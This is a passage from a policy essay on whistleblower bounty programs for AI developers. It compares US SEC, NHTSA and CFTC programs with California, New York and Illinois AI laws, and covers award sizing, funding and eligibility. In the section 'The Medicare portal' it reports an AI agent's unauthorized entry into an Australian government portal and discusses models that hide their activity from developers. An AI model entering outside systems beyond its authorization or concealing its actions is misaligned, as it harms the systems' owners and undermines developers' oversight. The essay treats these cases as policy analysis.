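Of the four triggers, false statements are probably the easiest to investigate. Suppose a developer publishes a summary that describes a model's biological risk as low, and an employee sends the authority the original test result, which shows the opposite. The authority can compare the two. If the company blacked out part of the summary to protect trade secrets, California law requires it to keep the full version for five years, so investigators know what to ask for. They need to establish what the company knew, what it told the public and whether the difference was material, but they don't have to decide how dangerous the model is.

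What managers knew is usually the hardest part to prove. California exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a company can argue that its staff read an ambiguous result in the most natural way. An insider can rebut this with messages in which a manager acknowledged that the result was bad before approving the summary.

Missing statements are even simpler. If the law required a developer to report an incident within 72 hours and an employee can show that the incident happened, the authority can check its own files for the report. The Illinois law entitles auditors to all the material they reasonably need, so from 2028 an employee who saw managers withhold test logs from the auditor could also report that the audit failed to meet the law's terms.

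This trigger encourages companies to be honest about danger more than to be safe. A company that published an alarming test result in full and released the model anyway would face no claim under it. The trigger could also make companies say less, because an employee might later prove any additional statement false. It therefore works best alongside rules about what companies must publish. California's required summaries are a start, but they cover only catastrophic risks.

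### Paying for car-safety reports

The United States already pays people to report vehicle safety problems, through a program that Congress created in December 2015 and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs. Employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships can claim awards. Their information must concern a defect, a failure to meet a safety standard or a breach of a reporting duty that is likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

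As at the SEC, the case must result in more than $1 million in sanctions, and the award is 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects. But the Secretary of Transportation may decide not to pay, which is also a weakness of the Senate's chip bill. If the company has an internal channel that protects employees from retaliation, the whistleblower must normally try it first. She can skip it if she reasonably expects retaliation or reasonably believes the company already knows.

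The program's first award went to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea. In 2016 he gave NHTSA internal documents about how Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had handled engines that could fail or catch fire. In November 2020 the companies agreed to penalties totaling $210 million, including $81 million in cash up front. In November 2021 NHTSA awarded Kim more than $24 million, or 30 percent of the cash.

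NHTSA penalized the companies for recalling 1.6 million vehicles too late and for giving it inaccurate information about the recalls. Kim's award therefore came from breaches of duties to act and to tell the truth, even though his report was valuable because drivers were in danger. Under US vehicle law, a manufacturer that determines that its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA, normally within five working days, and recall them. Because this duty covers any safety defect, the law doesn't need to list every way an engine can fail.

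California, New York and Illinois place no comparable general duty on AI developers. A legislature could create one by requiring developers to notify the regulator within a few days of discovering a dangerous capability that their safeguards do not contain. The employee in LawAI's example could then report the company's failure to notify as a violation, without waiting for anyone to get hurt. The main difficulty would be defining a dangerous capability. Carmakers and NHTSA have argued through decades of recalls and lawsuits about what makes a defect unreasonably risky. An AI regulator would start with no such history, so its first cases would be slow and it would lose some of them.

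NHTSA's program also shows that an agency can delay a bounty program after Congress approves it. The law gave the agency 18 months, until June 2017, to write detailed rules. It proposed them in April 2023 and finished them in December 2024, more than seven years late. For most of that time, an engineer considering reporting a defect could not know how NHTSA would apply the statute. Kim still received his award before the final rules existed, because the statute was detailed enough to operate without them. An AI bounty law should likewise define the eligible conduct, the award percentage and the claims process, so that an agency cannot suspend the program by failing to write rules.

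### Export controls and licenses

Export violations suit a bounty program because the line between legal and illegal conduct is relatively clear. A shipment either needed a license or did not, and invoices, customs forms and delivery records can show where the goods went. The authority doesn't have to judge whether a model is safe. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would base awards on export violations. But export law governs who receives a technology, so these awards would not cover reports about a developer that tested a model badly and released it only domestically.

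A license to develop AI could go much further. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training a model above a large computing threshold, and the permission would specify the training timeline, the expected capabilities and the security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions under which the developer could release it.

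An insider could report a breach of any of those conditions. An employee who saw the company skip a required experiment, or train a model larger than its permission allowed, would not have to argue that the result was dangerous. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorized use of a model, for example inside the company, among the main challenges for such a system. A regulator could easily miss internal use, while hundreds of employees might know about it. *Certified Safe* also recommends stronger whistleblower protections, although it presents them as less urgent than better methods of testing models.

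Licensing is a much bigger political decision than creating a bounty program, and giving whistleblowers clearer violations to report is not reason enough to adopt it. None of the three state laws requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. A drafter could still write the bounty law to cover breaches of any future AI license, so that it would not need amending if licensing were adopted.

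### Danger that breaks no law

No set of rules will cover every serious danger. The simplest response is to protect people who report dangers outside the rules, but pay awards only for reports of violations. LawAI recommends protecting anyone who believes in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Illinois already gives nearly the same protection to employees in every industry, and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses a similar standard for government workers.

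The alternative is a fixed award that does not depend on a fine. Because no court or regulator would have found a violation, somebody else would have to decide whether the report deserved payment. A panel of outside experts could do this in confidence, after the company had a chance to respond and staff confirmed that the documents were genuine. The panel could ask whether the danger was serious and specific, whether the developer knew about it and failed to respond properly, and whether the report led the authority or the company to do something. If so, the panel would choose a sum from a published scale.

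The panel's job would be more manageable if it asked whether the developer failed to respond to a danger. Every powerful model carries some danger, so a panel that asked only about danger could find grounds to pay almost anyone. It is easier to judge whether managers received a written warning and did nothing. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the protection-only bill in Congress, takes this approach. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) explains that the bill would cover reports of a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger.

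An award set by a panel would cover cases that an award based on a share of a fine cannot. It might also reduce the risk, raised in the previous section, that a program discourages people from making reports it does not pay for.

But such a panel would be difficult to run fairly. Its members would have to be independent of the industry, which is small, and most experts have worked for, advised or criticized the leading companies. They could not compel evidence unless the legislature gave them that power. They would spend public money rewarding accusations against companies that had obeyed the law, and would probably have to keep their reasons secret. Federal trade secret law gives immunity for confidential disclosures to the government only when they are made to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Without a new exemption, the panel could reward someone for a disclosure that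 exposed her to a lawsuit.

Protecting whistleblowers without paying them avoids most of these problems and should come first. If the research on crowding out is correct, the people most alarmed by an extreme danger are also the most likely to report it without payment. Panel awards are worth trying on a small scale once the authority has experienced staff and secure procedures. In the meantime, legislators can reduce the number of dangers that are lawful by adding reporting duties, which bounties can enforce in the ordinary way.

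### How exact the rules should be

If a law offered awards for reporting "unsafe AI development", many employees would sincerely believe they qualified. One engineer might think the company's tests were too easy, and another that it should have delayed a release by a month. Both could be right, but AI researchers often disagree about such questions, and the authority would have to settle each dispute before it could accept or reject a claim. False Claims Act suits concern a much better defined wrong, yet only about 30 percent of those in the sample described earlier settled.

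A vague rule can also discourage good reports, because an employee with strong evidence can't tell whether it meets the standard. If the rule is clear, such as a deadline for reporting an event, her lawyer can tell her whether the company broke it.

Very narrow rules fail in the opposite way, as another of LawAI's examples shows. A company discovers that its model gives effective instructions for making conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks, then lies to the public about the test. LawAI was writing about an early draft of SB 53, but the final law has the same problem. Conventional explosives are not among the listed weapons, so the lie would not be a false statement about catastrophic risk. An employee would have a violation to report only if the company's framework covered explosives.

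The single-incident requirement excludes harms spread across separate incidents. If a chatbot contributed to the deaths of 60 users in 60 separate cases, none would come close to the threshold. Ronickher and Rothberg object that SB 53's standard also leaves out harms such as biased hiring and damage to children's mental health. Their criticism is a little too broad, because the law also protects covered employees who report a violation of SB 53 itself, even if they can't show a catastrophic risk. But it is a fair criticism of what the law treats as dangerous, and a bounty tied to the same definitions would have the same gaps.

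The best compromise is to base awards on events that investigators can verify, so that whistleblowers don't have to estimate how many people might die. A law could cover the theft of model weights, the release of a model that failed one of the developer's own tests, or an AI agent's unauthorized entry into someone else's computer system. The regulator could add events to the list as new problems appeared. The list would still miss some dangers, so whistleblower protection should cover more conduct than the awards do.

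### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10. If an OpenAI employee had reported it to a US bounty program in August, would she have qualified for an award?

She probably would not have qualified under the AI statutes. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and reaching a portal is not in itself one of California's four critical safety incidents. It would count as a reportable harm only if it injured somebody or caused catastrophic damage. The category for deceptive models might apply if the agent had hidden its activity from OpenAI and doing so showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The company's delay in learning about the event is consistent with concealment, but also with nobody having read the logs.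 The EU's definition of a serious incident likewise requires consequences such as grave harm to health or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

Even if the event had counted under California law, the employee might have reported it too early. A developer has 15 days from discovery to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, and telling Australia would not have met that duty. If OpenAI learned of the incident on August 20, its deadline would have been September 4, so a report on August 21 would have described a violation that had not happened yet. A bounty program should treat such a report as eligible if the company later misses the deadline, because otherwise it would pay employees to wait.

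Reporting OpenAI's silence alone would not have qualified the employee for an award. She could have qualified if the company had told a regulator in late August that none of its agents had reached any outside government systems, because she could have reported that claim as false. She could also have qualified if the company's safety framework had promised faster notice to the owners of affected systems.

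The incident involved no obvious breach of export controls, and OpenAI had no AI development license to violate. Ordinary computer-crime law is also an uncertain basis for an award, because unauthorized-access offenses generally require a person who intended to gain access. There may be no such person when an AI agent acts on its own.

An expert panel might have paid her, but it would have needed to know what the agent could read or change in the portal, why it went there and whether it could do the same elsewhere. If the agent had only loaded a public login page, the danger would have been slight. If it had reached patient records or payment controls, the panel could reasonably have found a specific and substantial danger. The report would also have been useful, because it could have given Australia 10 to 40 more days of warning. But SB 53 names only the legislature, the governor, the federal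 government and state agencies as recipients when California officials pass on reports, so the warning would have had to reach Australia through Washington. A bounty law should let its authority alert a foreign government directly when that government's systems are at risk.

The case would have been much easier if developers also had to report any unauthorized entry by their agents into an outside system within 72 hours of discovering it. Investigators would have needed to establish only that the entry was unauthorized, when OpenAI discovered it and when OpenAI reported it. Notice on September 10 would have been late whichever day in August the company found out, and the employee could have qualified for an award without having to persuade anyone that a catastrophe was close.

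## Setting the size of the award and funding it

An employee with proof of a violation still has to decide whether reporting it is worth the risk. A simple formula describes her choice. She gains by reporting if

p × a × F + v > e × L

where

- p is the chance that her report leads to a fine that the authority collects
- a is the share of the fine that she receives as an award
- F is the size of the fine
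- v is the moral value she places on reporting, expressed in money
- e is the chance that her employer or others in the industry learn that she reported
- L is what exposure would cost her career

In this illustrative example, a researcher earns $1 million a year and puts no moral value on reporting, so v is zero. The program pays 30 percent, the most the SEC can pay. She thinks her report has a 10 percent chance of leading to a collected fine and a 30 percent chance of exposing her. She expects exposure would cost her $3 million, or three years' pay.

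If the fine is $1 million, the award is $300,000, and a 10 percent chance of receiving it is worth $30,000. The whistleblower's expected loss is $900,000, 30 times as much. She would break even only if the fine were $30 million.

| Inputs | Expected award from a $1 million fine | Expected loss | Fine needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $30,000 | $900,000 | $30 million |
| Award share of 50% | $50,000 | $900,000 | $18 million |
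| Exposure chance of 10% | $30,000 | $300,000 | $10 million |
| Collection chance of 50% | $150,000 | $900,000 | $6 million |
| Collection chance of 50% and exposure chance of 10% | $150,000 | $300,000 | $2 million |

Raising the award share helps this researcher only a limited amount, because the fine would have to reach $9 million even if the authority handed over all of it. An authority could help the researcher more by investigating well and keeping names secret than by paying generously without doing either.

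The assumed 10 percent chance of an award is far too high for the average tipster. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and made awards to 48 people. Excluding roughly 12,000 tips from two individuals, that is about one award for every 300 tips, although the awards were mostly for tips from earlier years. An insider with documents should have a much better chance.

Exposure could be both more likely and more costly than in the example. The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of Rewards* cites research by Tanya Marcum and Jacob Young in which 69 percent of whistleblowers reported losing their jobs or having to retire, and 64 percent reported being blacklisted in their field. The center campaigns for whistleblower awards, so it has a reason to choose striking figures, but Beri and Baker found career damage in about half of their cases, which is not much lower.

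The formula also leaves out some things that make reporting less attractive. It treats a 30 percent chance of losing $3 million as no worse than a certain loss of $900,000, though most people would pay something to avoid the gamble. It also omits lawyers' fees, taxes, and the wait for the award. If the award arrived five years after the report and the researcher discounted future money at 5 percent a year, the break-even fine would rise from $30 million to about $38 million.

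Most whistleblowers do place a moral value on reporting. With a $1 million fine, the researcher would report if that value exceeded $870,000. But a small award could also do harm. Suppose a colleague in the same position values reporting at $910,000, enough to make her report without any award. If an offer worth $30,000 made reporting feel like a sale and cut that value by 5 percent, or about $45,000, she would stay silent. If crowding out works like this, a program with very low fines may be worse than one that offers only protection.

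### Why low fines defeat the program

California's maximum fine of $1 million falls just short of the SEC's threshold, so under an SEC-style rule, a report of a single violation could not earn an award unless the state proved at least one more violation in the same action. Removing the threshold would make the report eligible, but for no more than $300,000.

New York's maximum fine of $3 million for a repeat violation exceeds the threshold and allows an award of up to $900,000. That equals the researcher's expected loss, so she would break even only if she were certain that the state would impose and collect the full fine.

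Fines that grow with the company's revenue change the result. If a US law copied the EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover, a developer with $1 billion in revenue could be fined $30 million, the researcher's break-even point. At $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million and the expected award $9 million. Regulators often impose much less than the maximum, so an employee should not count on these sums, but they are large enough to influence her.

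A fine based on turnover is too small for a start-up that has raised a lot of money but sold little. The EU addresses this with an alternative maximum of €15 million. A legislature could also tie the maximum to what the developer spent on training the model, which often reflects its resources better than sales do.

Higher fines would be needed even if awards didn't matter. Suppose a company expects to earn an extra $50 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model two months early. A $1 million fine would not deter the company, even if it knew that an employee would report the violation. An award can raise the chance that the company has to pay the fine, but it can't make the fine larger. Beri and Baker therefore recommend sanctions high enough to offset what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.

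### How large a share to pay

The most direct work on award size is legal scholar Yehonatan Givati's *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), which uses an economic model to find the smallest award that would deter a violation. The model accounts for what a whistleblower stands to lose by reporting, the chance that a true report fails, and the possibility of false reports.

In Givati's model, the award should rise with the ratio of the violator's gain to the sanction. A company that stands to gain a lot relative to the fine will obey the law only if it thinks a report is very likely, and larger awards make reports more likely. A minor violation may even call for a larger award than a serious one, because fines for minor violations are often low. The AI statutes set low fines for conduct that could be very profitable, so by this reasoning they need unusually large awards.

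The award should also rise when true reports often fail, since a whistleblower who expects the authority to drop her case needs a larger one to make up for the poor odds. In the formula above, if p falls by half, a or F must double to keep the expected award the same.

Givati's 2017 summary recommends larger awards for whistleblowers who have more to lose, such as young employees of a start-up compared with carmaker employees about to retire. But in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, Givati (2016) found that the relationship is "nonmonotonic", meaning that the best award rises with what they stand to lose over some range and falls over another. One plausible reason is that when the potential loss is extremely high, an award large enough to bring out honest reports would be too expensive or would attract too many false ones, so the government does better by relying on other methods. Beri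 and Baker, who cite the 2016 article, say the best award simply increases with the potential loss. That is a reasonable guide for ordinary cases but probably not for someone giving up tens of millions of dollars in pay and stock.

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, another theoretical paper, concludes that where employers retaliate severely against whistleblowers, awards should be larger and penalties for false reports tougher.

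Givati noted that neither the SEC nor the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which pays people who report tax violations, had built its award rules around the factors in his model. Doing so in full would be difficult. An authority can't easily measure how much a company hoped to gain from skipping a test, and if it paid people according to their salaries, an executive would earn more than a technician for the same evidence. A simpler approach is to set a wide range for awards and let the authority pay closer to the top when a whistleblower proves that she lost work because she reported.

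Beri and Baker suggest setting awards for AI whistleblowers above the usual 10 to 30 percent, unless the sanctions are large enough to provide the extra incentive. They also warn that a very generous program could make AI companies more hostile to other rules, such as audits, and say it may be better to expand a program gradually. Higher fines would draw the same opposition, but a drafter who can secure either a higher percentage or higher fines, and not both, should choose higher fines because they deter the company directly as well as increasing the award.

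### Why the award must stay below the fine

The award has to be smaller than the sanction. Otherwise, Beri and Baker explain, a company and an employee could profit by colluding. If a program paid $5 million for a report that led to a $2 million fine, they could arrange a violation, have the employee report it, pay the fine and split the remaining $3 million. Making the award a percentage of the money collected, instead of a fixed payment, rules out such a surplus.

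If the award is well below the fine, the company may be able to pay the employee to keep quiet. The researcher at her break-even point is indifferent between reporting and staying silent, so even a modest severance payment could buy her silence. If the possible fine is $30 million and the company has a 10 percent chance of being fined if she reports, her silence saves it an expected $3 million. Raising the award makes her silence more expensive, but the company can usually afford to outbid the program as long as the award is below the fine. The law should therefore void any agreement not to report, so that a company can't hold an employee to the silence it paid for.

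### When larger awards backfire

Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng's model gives another reason to limit the size of awards. In the model, a manager who discovers a defect, such as a safety flaw, decides whether to tell a worker, who can then fix it or report it to the authorities. According to the McCombs School of Business, moderate awards work as intended, with managers sharing what they know and workers fixing most defects and occasionally reporting misconduct.

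If the award is too large, workers prefer reporting a defect to fixing it. Managers expect this and stop telling them about defects. This can lead to fewer reports as well as slower repairs, because the workers who would report or fix a defect don't know it exists. Zheng points to Theranos, a blood-testing start-up whose founder tightly restricted information about its faulty devices, which made it hard for employees to see how serious the problems were.

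The result depends on the manager learning of the defect first and controlling who else learns of it. That is often untrue at an AI developer, where the engineers who run a test usually see the outcome before their managers do. But managers decide who works on which project and who can open which files. A company worried about whistleblowers could limit test results to a few trusted people, leaving other staff with less to report.

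The company could also choose to learn less itself. Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design* studies a manager who decides in advance how good the company's early warnings will be. A manager who wants to maximize the firm's value chooses a perfect warning system when there is no whistleblowing, but may choose a worse one when employees might report what the warnings reveal. An AI developer could similarly run fewer or easier tests for dangerous capabilities. This would be a serious loss, because the tests also help the company's engineers make the model safer.

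*Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) models a manager who can misuse company money and who privately describes a project's prospects to an employee. In the model, stronger incentives for whistleblowers reduced misconduct and made the company's share price more informative. But they could also lower the company's value, because the manager distorted what he told the employee.

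Awards may also change what employees tell their managers. In Iwasaki's (2025) model, internal reports become more likely as the outside award grows, then less likely, until they stop. Iwasaki's plain-language account, *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, explains that an employee who warns her employer in time may prevent the crime, which spares her the personal cost of reporting it outside but also removes her chance of an award. Once the award is large enough, most employees would rather wait for the crime and report it outside.

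All of these results come from theory. Dey and colleagues saw no drop in internal reporting when False Claims Act awards grew, but those increases were too small to show what a $50 million award would do inside a company of a few thousand people.

Regulators disagree about how to treat very large awards. The SEC may not reduce an award's percentage because the resulting sum is large, except for the small awards that it presumes should get 30 percent. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets and runs a similar program under the same 2010 law, can consider "potential adverse incentives from oversize awards", according to its *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026). The SEC's rule makes awards more predictable, which matters to an employee deciding whether to risk her career.

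The main danger is that managers may respond to the bounty by keeping everyone ignorant. An AI law can also address this by requiring developers to run specified tests, record the results and give the safety staff access to them. Keeping everyone ignorant would then involve a further violation that someone could report.

### Five ways to pay

A program can set and fund its awards in at least five ways, and a law can combine several of them.

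| Method | What determines the amount | Who provides the money | Pays if the authority collects no fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the fine | A percentage of what the authority collects | The violator | No |
| Guaranteed minimum | The percentage or a fixed sum, whichever is greater | The violator, plus a reserve or taxpayers | Yes, if the law requires only a confirmed violation |
| Fixed schedule | A published list of sums for different violations | A reserve, taxpayers or an industry fee | Yes |
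| Private prize | The donor's terms | The donor | Yes |
| Fine-insured bounty | A legal bounty for each violation | The violator's insurer | No, but insurance makes collection likely |

A share of the fine is the easiest award to fund, because the fine covers it. It also gives the whistleblower a reason to help investigators build the largest possible case. The share works much better when the law guarantees it. Before 2006, IRS awards were discretionary and could not exceed 15 percent of the money collected. In 2006, Congress made them mandatory, set the range at 15 to 30 percent and let whistleblowers appeal. Givati reports that the IRS later paid $104 million to one whistleblower, Bradley Birkenfeld, and $38 million to another.

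A guaranteed percentage doesn't help when little or no money is collected. A guaranteed minimum sum would solve this. Suppose a law paid 30 percent of the fine or $500,000, whichever was greater, once the authority had confirmed a violation. Confirming a violation is easier than collecting a fine, so suppose the researcher's chance of receiving an award rises from 10 to 30 percent. The expected award from a $1 million fine would then rise from $30,000 to $150,000. A company could not profit by arranging a violation, because the $500,000 would still be less than the fine. If the authority often settled for less than $500,000, the minimum would need to be lower.

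A fixed schedule pays a set sum for each type of violation instead of a percentage of the fine. The law might pay one sum for proof that a developer concealed a theft of model weights and a smaller one for proof that it filed an incident report late. An employee could look up what her evidence was worth before taking any risk. The schedule could also reflect the danger of the conduct as well as the size of the fine, so it suits the expert panel described earlier. But to match an expected loss of $900,000 with a 30 percent chance of success, the payment would have to be $3 million, three times California's maximum fine. A big developer is unlikely to stage a violation for the $2 million left after the fine, since the publicity would cost it more. A shell company might, so for small companies the schedule should cap each payment below the fine.

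The closest existing example of setting the percentage in advance is the treatment of small awards. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed to copy the SEC's presumption of a full 30 percent when the award would be no more than $5 million, which is the case when the authority collects no more than about $16.7 million. The CFTC estimated that the rule would cover about 82 percent of successful claims. Setting the percentage in advance leaves less to argue about. CFTC staff had been debating exact percentages even when little money was involved, and the average successful claimant had waited more than two and a half years from the application deadline to the final order.

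Private donors could offer a prize without waiting for a legislature. A foundation might promise $2 million to anyone whose report led a regulator to confirm that a developer had hidden a dangerous test result. A prize could also reward reports of serious dangers that break no law. But employees would have to trust the donor to pay, and a donor who owned shares in a rival company would have a financial interest in the outcome. A private organization also lacks a government's power to compel evidence, and federal trade secret immunity would not cover disclosures to a foundation. Donors should therefore pay into an independent trust that rewards people only for reports to an authority and has no access to the evidence.

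### Fine-insured bounties

In the most radical proposal, *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the economist Robin Hanson would use private bounty hunters to enforce criminal law in general. Everyone would have to buy insurance covering at least a few million dollars of legal liability. Courts would punish nearly all crimes with fines, which the insurers would pay. Anyone who gathered the evidence and convinced a court that a crime had occurred would collect a bounty.

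The insurers are meant to do much of the prevention, since an insurer that must pay a client's fines has good reason to charge risky clients more, or to insure them only if they accept monitoring. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson suggested setting each fine at the harm the crime does to society, divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus enforcement costs. If a crime caused $100 million of harm and the authorities caught one offender in four, the fine would be $400 million plus enforcement costs.

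*Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies fine-insured bounties to AI. In its example, Arkansas fines anyone who tries to advance AI $1,000 and gives the money to whoever turned them in. The post calls that figure arbitrary and favors much larger sums. Large AI projects would be especially exposed because each additional coworker might report everyone else. Insurers could charge more to people with a history of buying the chips used to train AI. The post calls the idea a "hare-brained scheme". It is meant to stop AI progress altogether, while an ordinary bounty program punishes only specified misconduct.

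The post notes that people who turned themselves in would pay the fine to themselves, but it overlooks how serious this problem is. A company could do the same thing less openly by having a friend report it first and return the money. If a court could not then fine the company again for the same conduct, the law would deter nobody. The government can prevent this by keeping part of the fine, but Hanson warns that governments may cause crimes to collect fines that are much larger than the bounty. He also warns that hunters may cause crimes to report them if the bounty is much larger than the fine.

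Hanson also proposed, in *Expand Bounty Hunting*, that the bounty should rise slowly with the time since the crime, so that easy cases would pay little and hard ones more. This is a sensible way to attract outside investigators, who compete to solve a case first, but it suits insiders poorly. If only three people at an AI company know about a stolen model, each could earn more by waiting while the thief uses the model. The SEC instead reduces awards for unreasonable delay in reporting.

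Insurance also has limits. No insurer could pay for the harm from the worst AI catastrophes, so the fines could never be as large as Hanson's rule requires. Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes fine-insured bounties for dangerous technologies, proposes ordinary jail for offenders who can't pay. It mainly aims to deter wealthy people, for whom a large fine is a real threat. Hanson was also unsure how to handle privacy and the ownership of evidence, a bigger problem when the evidence may be a company's most valuable secret or instructions for making a weapon.

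An ordinary AI bounty law could usefully borrow one part of the proposal by requiring developers of frontier models to carry insurance or post a bond that would pay any fine. Whistleblowers would then be less likely to go unpaid after winning a case because the company had run out of money. The insurer would also want to inspect the company's safety practices before setting a price. The legislature would have to make sure that insurers were allowed to cover such fines, and it should require the company to pay a substantial part itself so that the company still has a reason to avoid violations.

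### Keeping the fund solvent

Even a program that pays awards entirely from fines needs somewhere to hold the money, because the authority may collect a fine years before it decides who deserves a share. The SEC's Investor Protection Fund began fiscal 2025 with about $362 million and ended it with about $319 million. It paid whistleblowers about $170 million during the year, much of which the SEC had already set aside for earlier awards, and earned about $16 million in interest. New deposits were minus $746,000. The fund can take in ordinary new deposits only when its balance is below $300 million, so it drew on its existing balance, as Congress intended.

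The CFTC's Customer Protection Fund works the same way, but its threshold is only $100 million, which has repeatedly caused trouble. The CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) explains that deposits depend on the fund's balance when a penalty arrives, not on the awards the agency expects to pay. The GAO's *B-324469* (2013), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, confirms that a large penalty can push the fund far above $100 million if it arrives when the balance is just below that amount. The same penalty adds nothing if the balance is already just above the threshold.

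Suppose the fund holds $120 million when the CFTC collects a $1 billion penalty in a case that began with a whistleblower. None of the penalty goes into the fund. If the agency later grants a 20 percent award, it owes $200 million and is $80 million short. The law then directs additional penalties into the fund to cover the gap, but the whistleblower has to wait for that money.

A shortfall caused by a single large award could also leave the CFTC unable to pay the staff who process other awards. The same fund pays for the agency's whistleblower office and its customer education office, and awards take priority over both. About 42 percent of the CFTC's enforcement actions in fiscal 2024 involved whistleblowers, so closing the whistleblower office would damage much of the agency's enforcement work.

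In 2021 Congress created a separate account of up to $10 million for the two offices' expenses. The National Whistleblower Center's *Fund the CFTC Whistleblower Program* lists emergency measures in 2021, 2024 and 2025 to keep the program going. The account expired on September 30, 2025, and its money went back into the main fund. This caused no immediate crisis because the main fund held $212.7 million on that date, according to Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*. But the office's salaries were no longer kept separate from its awards. The *CFTC Whistleblower Protection and Program Improvement Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Grassley and Fetterman, would change how long money in the expense account remains available.

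The CFTC Office of Inspector General suggested a better rule, which is to base the program's funding on its expected needs from pending cases. The chips bill that the U.S. Senate passed comes close to this for awards. Fines from whistleblower cases would go into the bill's fund, except for money that the law reserves for crime and terrorism victims, so each ordinary case would bring in more than enough to pay its own awards. At the end of the year, the money needed for outstanding awards would stay in the fund and the rest would go to the Treasury.

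The bill is weaker on running costs. The Bureau of Industry and Security would pay them from its existing budget until the fund received its first deposits. After that, the fund could pay for staff and investigations, but it could not save money for them from one year to the next. If a year with large fines was followed by a year with none, the office would have money set aside for old awards but none guaranteed for reading new reports. The House version's $100 million reserve would reduce this risk.

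An AI program would be even more vulnerable under current fines. If a state collected three maximum fines of $1 million in a year and paid 30 percent awards, it would have $2.1 million left. That would cover about ten employees at $200,000 each, including benefits and office costs, but only if the state won three cases every year, and it would probably win none in its first.

The law should therefore fund awards and staff separately. It should set aside 30 percent of every fine in a whistleblower case for awards, whatever the fund's balance, and hold that money until the authority has decided all the claims. Staff should have a regular budget that does not depend on winning cases. The legislature could fund this budget from general taxes or an annual fee on large developers. The CLARITY Act, a recent digital-assets bill, would let the CFTC charge a similar fee to companies that register under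 it. If ten AI developers each paid $500,000 a year, the office would have $5 million a year before it collected its first fine.

A guaranteed minimum or fixed schedule needs a reserve as well, because some of those awards will not be funded by a fine. The authority can estimate the size of the reserve from the number of payments it expects. If it planned for four awards of $500,000 a year without a collected fine, it would need $2 million, and twice that to cover an unusually busy year. The law should require the authority to pay in full and on time even if the reserve runs out, with the treasury making up the difference. The whistleblower has already taken the risk by then, and colleagues who see her waiting for the next company to be fined may be less willing to report.

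## Deciding who may claim

Most whistleblower programs let anyone with original information claim an award, with listed exceptions. The chips bill that the U.S. Senate passed does this by defining a whistleblower as "any individual" who tells the Commerce Department about a possible violation. The car-safety program instead lists the kinds of worker who may claim. Open eligibility suits AI better, because a list of job types written today could easily miss a technician at a rented data center or an outside evaluator working at the developer's office.

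Most of the SEC's exceptions, set out in US federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*), depend on how a person got the information. For example, an executive who saw a fraud herself can claim, but one who heard about it through a colleague's complaint normally can't.

| How the person got the information | SEC rule | Senate chips bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work as an employee or contractor | Eligible | Eligible |
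| Compliance or internal audit work | Excluded, with exceptions | Excluded, with exceptions |
| An audit that securities law requires | Excluded, with exceptions | Excluded, with exceptions |
| An outside firm's investigation of possible violations | Excluded, with exceptions | Not mentioned |
| Legal advice to a client | Excluded unless lawyers' conduct rules allow disclosure | Not mentioned |
| A crime, such as hacking | Excluded if a US court finds a crime | Excluded, with exceptions |

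If a compliance officer who can't claim passes her information to a friend, the SEC bars the friend from claiming too, unless the report is about the officer's own misconduct.

### Insiders, officials and outsiders

At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied worked for the organization they reported, and the SEC puts the share of insiders in its own program at 62 percent. Employees are therefore the main group an AI law has to attract. Contractors deserve the same treatment, since they often see the same evidence and a company can usually end a contract more easily than a job. Former staff should qualify too, because even those with a grudge can provide accurate documents. They would probably be a small group, since most of Beri and Baker's insiders reported while still employed there.

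People who took part in the violation are a harder case. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in the same sample were complicit. An engineer who deleted a test log on her manager's orders may be the only person who can prove that the log existed, so barring her would protect the manager. The SEC lets such people claim but can reduce their awards. The chips bill has no rule on participants. It lists four factors for setting an award (accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness), and the organizer of a smuggling ring could score well on all of them. An AI law should pay subordinates who followed orders, reduce awards for people who profited, and pay nothing to anyone who planned the violation or caused it in order to report it.

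Lawyers should generally be ineligible for bounties based on what they learn from clients. If a company's lawyer could be paid for reporting managers' questions to the government, managers would stop asking whether their plans were legal. The SEC's exception for disclosures allowed by lawyers' professional conduct rules is still worth copying, because most US states let lawyers reveal confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

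Government employees already have a duty to act on what they find at work. The chips bill excludes federal employees acting within their duties, but not state or foreign officials. A customs inspector in another country could therefore claim an American award for doing his job, and might withhold a finding from his own government to do so. An AI law should exclude any official acting within her duties. It should still let a civil servant claim if she uses an AI model at work and notices that the developer misstated its tests, because policing developers is not her job.

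Outside researchers can qualify through their own analysis, but analysis of public material must reveal something not already generally known.

### Compliance staff and the 120-day wait

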